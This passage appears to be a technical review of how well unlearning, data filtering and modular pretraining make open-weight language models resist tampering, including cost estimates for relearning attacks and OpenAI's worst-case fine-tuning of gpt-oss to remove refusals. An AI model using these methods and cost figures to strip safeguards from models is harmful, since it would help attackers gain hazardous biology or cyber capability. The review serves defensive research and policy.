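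These figures measure tamper resistance and are weaker evidence about whether the knowledge was removed. An ordinary Llama that had unlearned nothing started at 48% in this test and also rose past 60%, taking about 20 steps at the third-lowest learning rate. The models must therefore have learned something from the attack, whether biology or the test format. It is more useful to compare how many steps each model took. At the same learning rate, TAR took about 76, roughly four times as many as the ordinary model.

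Rosati and colleagues argue that most of these defences work, in effect, by slowing training, and they built SpecDef to do so deliberately. It stretches some of the model's weight matrices by a huge factor and inserts layers that cancel the stretch. The model's answers barely change, but its loss surface becomes so steeply curved that normal fine-tuning wrecks the model at every learning rate they tried.

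They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce a stretch of size M to its kth root. Tripling the model, for example, reduces a stretch of 1,000,000 to 100. The defender can freely multiply M by a thousand, but the enlargement the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. In a test on a small model, SpecDef's extra layers raised the number of weights from 360 million to 876 million. To undo the largest stretch in that test, the attacker had to enlarge the model further, to about 5 billion weights. That version used only 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. The proof covers any defence that relies on slowing training through the shape of the loss surface, but it does not apply to a model whose weights lack the information to begin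 with.

### Changing what unlearning changes

Another approach makes the edit harder to reverse. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that ordinary unlearning installs one shared mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, so retraining on any part of the set disables it. The method splits the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training preserves its knowledge of B and C, then unlearns A and B while preserving C, and finally unlearns all three. A mechanism specific to A should then survive when an attacker retrains the model on B.

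In a toy classification task, retraining on part B restored accuracy on part A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. The protection was one-way, since retraining on A still restored B. Qian and colleagues found a similar one-way barrier when they applied layered RMU to Zephyr, so an attacker who has material from part A gains the most. Fine-tuning on raw documents instead of multiple-choice questions also weakened the barrier, raising accuracy by a further 6 to 10 points on average.

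*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has produced stronger numbers. Its method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), rests on the theory that fine-tuning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most. Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU deletes those directions from the activation vector h:

P(h) = h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ

The vₖ are the direction of the average activation and the few directions of greatest variance. Directional ablation uses the same deletion, but here it happens during training, so that the loss mostly changes the model along minor directions.

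MCU has little effect by itself and works best when combined with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes the dominant directions from the weight updates instead of from the loss. Both are added to a base method, MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original direction, much as circuit breaking does with other vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker trains on 80% of the biology facts and accuracy is measured on the other 20%, as in Deeb and Roger's design.

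| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

A model that stays near guessing after this attack, with its MMLU score almost intact, is a far better result than TAR's. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which cut the score after the attack by 29 points, while MCU cut it by about 3 more. MCU's extra gain in biology could be chance, because a single test group in Deeb and Roger's design has at most 157 questions, which gives a score near 27% a standard error of about 3.5 points. MCU lowered scores more for cybersecurity (from 37.2% to 31.6%) and for dates of historical events (from 39.4% to 30.9%), and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*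 reports further gains on Gemma and Qwen models. When the researchers instead deleted an equal number of middling or random directions, the scores after the attack were close to those with CIR alone, which supports the claim that MCU's gain depends on deleting the dominant directions.

The paper focuses on relearning and does not establish how well MCU resists jailbreaks or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and can revive unlearned knowledge. Its theory assumes that training is a series of small, roughly linear changes, but a determined attacker does not have to train that way. Rosati and colleagues did not include CIR or MCU in their comparison, so the strongest recent candidates have not been through the test that the other methods failed.

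### A common test

Defences are hard to compare partly because each team has used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. The benchmark is meant to make such claims comparable. It applies nine kinds of tampering to each model and searches automatically for the most damaging settings, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that rule, the search can favour models that comply with every request but are no longer capable enough to help. When the search ignored general ability, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell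 from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1, and the worst attack brought every model above 0.74. Circuit breaking offered no durable protection. TAR lowered the score under the worst attack by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

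These results show how long a model keeps refusing harmful requests. TamperBench leaves defences that rely on missing knowledge for later work, so it can't yet rank unlearning methods. It does search for the worst settings, which the early TAR tests did not.

### Whether durability is a well-defined goal

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that better benchmarks will be enough. Two of the four authors are at ETH Zurich and two at Anthropic, and Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr also worked on the ETH Zurich attacks. *Position* compares today's problems with an older one, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have not solved that problem after a decade of work, even though the attacker could only alter the input within a fixed limit and success was easy to measure.

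A defence against fine-tuning faces an attacker who can alter both the input and the model. This attacker's search space is often a thousand times larger than that of an attacker who can alter only the input. The evaluator must also get many more settings right, and a mistake in any of them can make a weak defence look strong. Unlearning is also harder to define. Removing the influence of one training example is precisely defined and even has exact solutions, but nobody can say precisely which texts make up "knowledge of bioweapons" or where it ends and virology begins. In their position paper, Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on smaller problems with formal definitions. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts is arguably one such problem, and the MCU results show that a method can make measurable progress on it. The position paper's warning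 applies to extending this work from a few hundred separate facts to a whole field of science.

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to break the model, and security, where someone is. A defence that slows fine-tuning could keep ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident and deter attackers with little skill or computing power. Qi and colleagues accept that this would be progress, as long as developers claim no more than that. TamperBench offers some evidence that a defence can help against weaker attacks. In an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team had tuned it, but it made almost no difference against the full-strength attack.

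The argument for making attacks more expensive is sound, but defenses so far add little expense. Rosati and colleagues concede that even a large training bill would not stop a state that wanted a weapon, and one skilled person can share a modified model with everyone else. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Rated the same way, TAR would resist fewer than 80 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, according to the 2026 figures.

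## Models trained without the hazardous text

The methods described so far all start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Attacking a model that never saw it shows how a model responds when it truly lacks the knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several such models from scratch for a project called Deep Ignorance.

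### The two-stage filter

The filter starts with a list of keywords, which a language model drew from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. A training document that contains at least two of these terms counts as suspect. A small classifier then reads only the suspect documents and returns those it judges harmless to the training data. The keyword search clears more than 90% of documents almost for free, so the classifier needed only 0.83% as many operations as training the model. (In machine time the filter was less cheap, since the whole run occupied 80 H100 graphics processors for about a day and a half.)

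Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more instructive and specialised material in a final annealing phase. Both the "strong" and "weak" filters used only the keyword list on the pretraining documents and removed 8.42% of them, so most of the protection came from a crude word list. For the annealing documents, the strong filter again used only the keyword list and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%.

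A word list also removes a lot of harmless biology, and the classifier is not very precise either. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on standard tests.

The experiment was easier than a developer's real task in two ways. The keywords came from the forget set, which shares sources with the WMDP questions, so the filter was closely fitted to the test. The models were also weak for their size, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related text from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of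 harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to guessing, a useful reduction but far from complete removal of the knowledge.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to a filtered model

Before tampering, the filtered models did not look clearly better than a model protected by circuit breaking. They scored near chance on the cloze subset of the WMDP biology questions, but the circuit-breaking model scored lower than they did on the robust multiple-choice subset.

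After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-breaking model quickly regained its biology score, while the filtered models' scores did not change. All the models received the same harmless text, so the answers must have remained in the circuit-breaking model's weights.

The ETH Zurich experiments lacked this control, which supports their interpretation that unlearning blocks hazardous knowledge without removing it. Training an unlearned model on ten general biology texts can undo the blocking, but a filtered model still has to learn the material from text that contains it.

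O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the hazardous text in the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than the few hundred steps that usually defeat other methods. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in every test except an attack that alters the activations directly. That attack raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores, and the team suspects that it taught the models test-taking shortcuts instead of biology.

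The team also had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to overcome than ignorance. This didn't work, and fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text about biology helped them exploit the test.

Filtering seems to work better for some targets than others. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into toxic replies, apparently because they never learned to recognise toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text. Their guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it thoroughly.

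### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had a language model write a question about each one. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as did the unfiltered model.

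Filtering does not remove a model's ability to read a scientific abstract, so a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both protections mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

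How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the retrieved text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person whose search tool can find the hazardous passage could also read it without the model. That is true of single facts, but it is less reassuring for a capable model that can combine many passages and explain them to a novice. These tests did not measure that ability.

### Filtering words instead of documents

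Hazardous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents either keeps those sentences or discards the useful text around them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

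The study measured the effect of filtering as a loss of compute. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the filter has slowed medical learning 100-fold. For the largest models, removing whole documents slowed it about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with model size, because larger models draw more of their skill on a subject from text about that subject and so lose more when that text is missing.

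Either kind of filter depends on labels, and labels for trillions of tokens will contain mistakes. Any hazardous text that a filter misses stays in the training data.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the harm from hazardous text that filters miss. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small, dedicated set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

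In their larger experiment, the dedicated part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then depends on the label:

- On text labelled hazardous, only the dedicated weights change.
- On text labelled safe, the dedicated weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
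- On unlabelled text, everything is active and all the weights can change.

Knowledge from mislabelled text still tends to end up in the dedicated weights, an effect the team calls absorption. Once these weights have learned to predict virology, for example, they are active on any virology text, whatever its label. Training most strongly adjusts the weights that already contribute most to a prediction, so a virology paper that the labelling missed mainly changes the dedicated weights. The team checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled examples affected each group of weights, and found the expected pattern.

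They also measured how much knowledge escaped. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

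With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but the largest is about a hundredth the size of the Deep Ignorance models.

In the realistic test, the team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. SGTM removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general ability, even when the filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

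| Protection | Steps to match the unfiltered model | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering does, and for seven times as long as RMU. Deletion works here because the developer knows where the knowledge is, whereas RMU is applied after pretraining has already spread it through the network. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

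*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for each subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version, which would have meant five runs in the paper's experiment.

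GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM did much better, scoring 0.60 to filtering's 0.85. The score measures how much a model still knows about the unwanted subjects, so lower is better. A score of 0.60 means that the model predicts texts on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

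A score of 0.60 also shows how much a model can infer about a subject from the rest of its training data. The attack in these experiments used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to succeed at least partly, as it would against filtering. They also don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would weaken the separation.

### Filtering viral proteins

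In October 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested filtering on protein language models. These models read sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some already leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

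Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. The broadest training-data filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

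Filtering viral proteins out of the training data was effective, especially for larger models. The team compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the two sets of models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

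The team then recovered the filtered models' lost performance by fine-tuning them on the missing viral families. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids cost the most. It took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Smaller models cost less, and the two smallest had regained their performance by the first check.

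The models apparently learned the viral material from the supplied sequences rather than recovering it from elsewhere. Filters that removed only some viral families mainly harmed predictions for those families, so training on other viruses was a poor substitute. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filtered model's gain doesn't show that it recovered the missing knowledge.

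Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, all with the same architecture, and their tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Their cost estimate is still informative. If anything, it is too high, because they tried only one kind of attack and another might cost less.

### The price of 10,000 steps

One study reports that filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the other reports that spending $80 was enough to undo it. These results are compatible because 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost little.

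The following is an original rough estimate, not a published figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model require

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The longest Deep Ignorance attack takes about 10 hours on one H100 and costs about $41. This estimate uses Maiwald and colleagues' assumption that training achieves 34% of the H100's maximum speed, which is about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format they used. The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attacker needs less than a thousandth of the developer's compute.

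Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar figure through a different calculation, based on O'Brien and colleagues' report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer processor. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs and estimate that one cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same hourly price, which changes little.

If an unlearned model of the same size recovered the knowledge after 100 such steps, undoing the unlearning would cost about 40 cents. Filtering withstands a hundred times as many steps, but that raises the cost only to about 40 dollars. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the leaders of Deep Ignorance, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The later figures make that hard to defend, because the model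 lacked the knowledge but could still acquire it from the right texts.

Large multiples can mislead in the same way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they paused normal training to push the model away from some of the medical text that the filter had removed. A 1-billion-parameter model protected by filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

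The table applies the same formula and prices to several of these experiments and excludes set-up time. The figures for the protein model are the published ones.

| Experiment | Protection | Fine-tuning tokens | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | Filter | 300 million (longest attack) | 10 hours | $41 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3B | Filter | 0.8–1.3 billion | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |
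| Shilov and colleagues, 254M | SGTM | 184 million, half of them biology | 14 minutes | $1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1B | Filter | 0.10 million | 2 seconds | under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1B | Filter and suppression | 2.09 million | 38 seconds | 4 cents |

The models and the definitions of success differ between rows, so the rows don't rank the methods. Matching an unfiltered model's average prediction of medical papers is probably much easier than learning the facts in them, since a good part of the improvement comes from vocabulary and style. This may also explain why filtering's lead over RMU varies so much between studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, judged by prediction, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, though undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

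Attacks may require more training as models grow. They did among the protein models, because larger models had more to regain, and Glarou and Jaggi's suppression also held longer in larger models. Each token also takes more compute to process in a larger model, but the developer's own training compute grows too. As a share of pretraining tokens, the tokens needed for an attack fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments and rose in the protein study. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

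### Absence does not guarantee slow learning

Even a complete lack of information does not guarantee a minimum length for an attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this with deliberately simple models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In one of these models, the output contains no information about the right answers, yet the model learns them in a single training step because everything else it needs is already in place.

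The converse holds as well. Take a model that consists of one number, starting at 0. It trains once on a secret that is either +1 or −1, then many times on harmless examples whose value is 0, and each step moves it a tenth of the way to its target. After the secret it stands at +0.1 or −0.1. After 50 harmless examples it stands at

±0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ ±0.0005

The model now behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the secret, and fine-tuning it on the secret takes practically as long. But anyone who reads the sign of the number knows the secret with certainty. The speed of relearning can therefore understate or overstate what the weights hold.

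Rosati and colleagues also examined the released Deep Ignorance models. A model's weights can be changed so that it gives identical answers but responds differently to fine-tuning. After such a change, the filtered model reached 69.3% in a short attack on the questions it was trained on, about the same as the 68.9% reached by the unfiltered model with its original weights. A change in the other direction made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

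Their results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the original unfiltered model 60.0%. The difference is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. Still, these questions test knowledge better than the ones used in training, which a model can memorise. The experiment does show that a count of steps partly reflects how the weights happen to be written. It doesn't affect the finding that Wikipedia articles restored nothing in the filtered models.

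### Access to the missing data

An attacker needs the hazardous text to teach a filtered model what it is missing, but can recover hazardous knowledge from an unlearned model without that text. Training on harmless biology papers or school mathematics, or deleting a few directions, can restore the knowledge in an RMU model, but none of these methods supplies the text that was filtered out.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and they expect good data to become the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting suitable texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If the texts cost $20,000, computing would be about 0.2% of the total cost. The WMDP figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, since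 much of it presumably paid for writing and checking questions, and nobody knows how carefully an attacker would have to choose the texts.

For viral proteins, this obstacle hardly exists. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Filtering therefore offers the least protection where the missing material is public and well organised, and the most where it is secret, scattered or never written down.

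GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them. Undoing it has historically taken time and expertise. Coding agents may now supply some of both, though they can't supply sequences that nobody has published. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data. They found that a model needs examples from a viral family to predict that family well, which is some evidence that such controls would work.

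## What a safety argument for open weights can rest on

Filtering training data resists tampering better than other known safeguards, but an attacker who has the removed texts can undo it for tens of dollars. A developer who publishes weights must therefore expect someone to strip out the safeguards, and needs another reason to think the release acceptable. The developer can set out that reasoning in a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, is a useful example because the company published the tests behind its decision.

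### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this ignores what an attacker could do to the model after release. They fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured its capabilities. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

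The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability intact. For biology, the team also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and on a mix of specialist datasets, including the WMDP biology and chemistry questions and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

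In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's internal "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already placed o3, one of its closed models, below that threshold, so a score below o3's was some evidence that gpt-oss was below the threshold too. To see what the release would add, the team also tested the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

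In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models averaged about the same. Gpt-oss generally beat the three other open models tested, but mostly by small margins. It led DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points on the SecureBio tests. Its clearest lead over all three was on troubleshooting questions that experts had written about their own laboratories' protocols.

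Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that threshold even with the company's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision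 to release.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate or an unlearned model's WMDP score, because the argument still holds if someone removes the safeguards. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, since the team did not maliciously fine-tune those models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

OpenAI's worst-case estimate may be too low, however. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. The estimate can also go out of date, because the released weights cannot be withdrawn and will stay available to attackers who have better data and methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

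OpenAI's safety argument for gpt-oss hardly depended on any safeguard in the weights. The company had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. But when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as one would expect if the datasets had not been cut.

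### Three premises

A safety argument for open weights can use the following premises:

- Capability: the model, as released, cannot give an attacker serious help.
- Cost: attackers cannot give it that ability cheaply enough to matter.
- Marginal risk: even at its most dangerous, the model adds little to what people can already get.

The capability premise needs the cost premise, because a model's lack of hazardous capability gives no protection if an attacker can restore that capability in an afternoon. The marginal-risk premise can support a release on its own, provided that the existing level of risk is tolerable. OpenAI addressed capability and cost together by measuring the model's capability after an expensive attack, and addressed marginal risk by comparing the model with other open models.

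Unlearning is most useful for arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. A developer could show that the edited model scores near chance in several answer formats, including written answers, and on questions that can't be answered by picking the longest option. This evidence would fail if a single prompt brought the answers back, as meaningless filler text did for ELM. It would also fail if the benchmark left out a dangerous task. WMDP mostly tests facts, whereas several of OpenAI's tests asked the model to find mistakes in procedures or plan a series of steps. A developer relying on unlearning would need results on tasks like these too.

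For the cost premise, the relevant evidence is how much capability returns as the attacker spends more, measured over many kinds of attack. An attacker will choose the cheapest, so

cost of restoring = min(cost of recovery, cost of relearning, cost of supplying the information in the prompt)

Hazardous knowledge that is only suppressed is cheap to recover. Truly removing it would make recovery impossible but would not change the other two costs. At best, then, an unlearned model with no hazardous knowledge left would be about as safe as a model trained on well-filtered data. If the missing texts are public, an attacker might still undo the protection by fine-tuning on them for about $50, which is 0.05% of a $100,000 laboratory budget.

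No published unlearning method yet supports this premise well. RMU fails outright. The combination of CIR and MCU looks most promising, but it needs adversarial re-testing like that done on TAR.

Unlearning adds almost no support to the premise that a release poses little marginal risk. If comparable open models already have the dangerous knowledge, a new release adds little risk whether or not its developer has unlearned anything. If they lack it, the fair comparison is between those models and the new model after an attack, so the argument again depends on the resources the attack requires.

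Marginal risk is also the easiest premise to abuse. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best open model before it. Each release looks marginal, but together they raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. A closed model is also a poor baseline for an equally capable open one, because its owner can monitor it and switch it off. Publishing the open model can therefore add risk that the scores don't measure.

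The capability premise has probably become harder to defend since gpt-oss. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High in biology. That November, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put leading open models less than a year behind leading closed ones. If the gap in biology is similar, the best open models of late 2026 should have reached ChatGPT Agent's level, and a developer could no longer argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its model's capability is low. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that continued safe releases would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

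### Why unlearning carries more weight on a hosted model

A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model through an interface can use weaker evidence, because most users can only send prompts. In tests by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered much less knowledge from unlearned models than tampering did. O'Brien and colleagues write that suppression added after training is plausibly effective only when the weights are kept private.

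Unlearning can also be combined with other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defence in depth, meaning several independent safeguards, so that one can hold when another fails. If a filter on the company's servers misses one hazardous request in ten, an unlearned model gives a useful answer to one in five, and the failures are independent, then one hazardous request in 50 gets a useful answer. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer avoids the filter, and a little fine-tuning may make the model answer nearly everything. Safeguards built into the weights are not independent, since one round of fine-tuning can remove several at once.

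A safeguard on a hosted model can also help by forcing an attacker to make repeated attempts. The 2025 key update reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A company that notices the first few failures can close the account before the tenth attempt, but nobody monitors the attempts of someone who has downloaded the weights.

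A company that hosts its model can also change it after release. Hosting does not guarantee safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the owners can patch these models. A company can also reapply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes its model, as RMU's inventors intended.

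In an extreme case, the company can withdraw the model altogether. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The requirement was unrelated to unlearning, but no developer could have complied with it for a model that users had already downloaded.

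All of this depends on the weights staying private. If someone steals them, the hosted model's unlearning gives no more protection than it would have after a deliberate release.

### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues argue that a model might still be dangerous even if a method removed every fact in the forget set and no attack could recover any of them. Their reason is that facts are comparatively localised, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost its information about security exploits might work them out again from basic programming concepts, and the developer can't add those concepts to the forget set without making the model useless to programmers.

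The same information can also be harmful or valuable depending on who asks. Details of a software flaw help the person repairing it as much as the person attacking it, and an edit to the weights affects both. Barez and colleagues add that a model that no longer understands a type of flaw may fail to recognise or avoid it in new situations, so some safeguards may need the knowledge that unlearning would delete. They regard privacy as the most promising use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable records rather than an ability.

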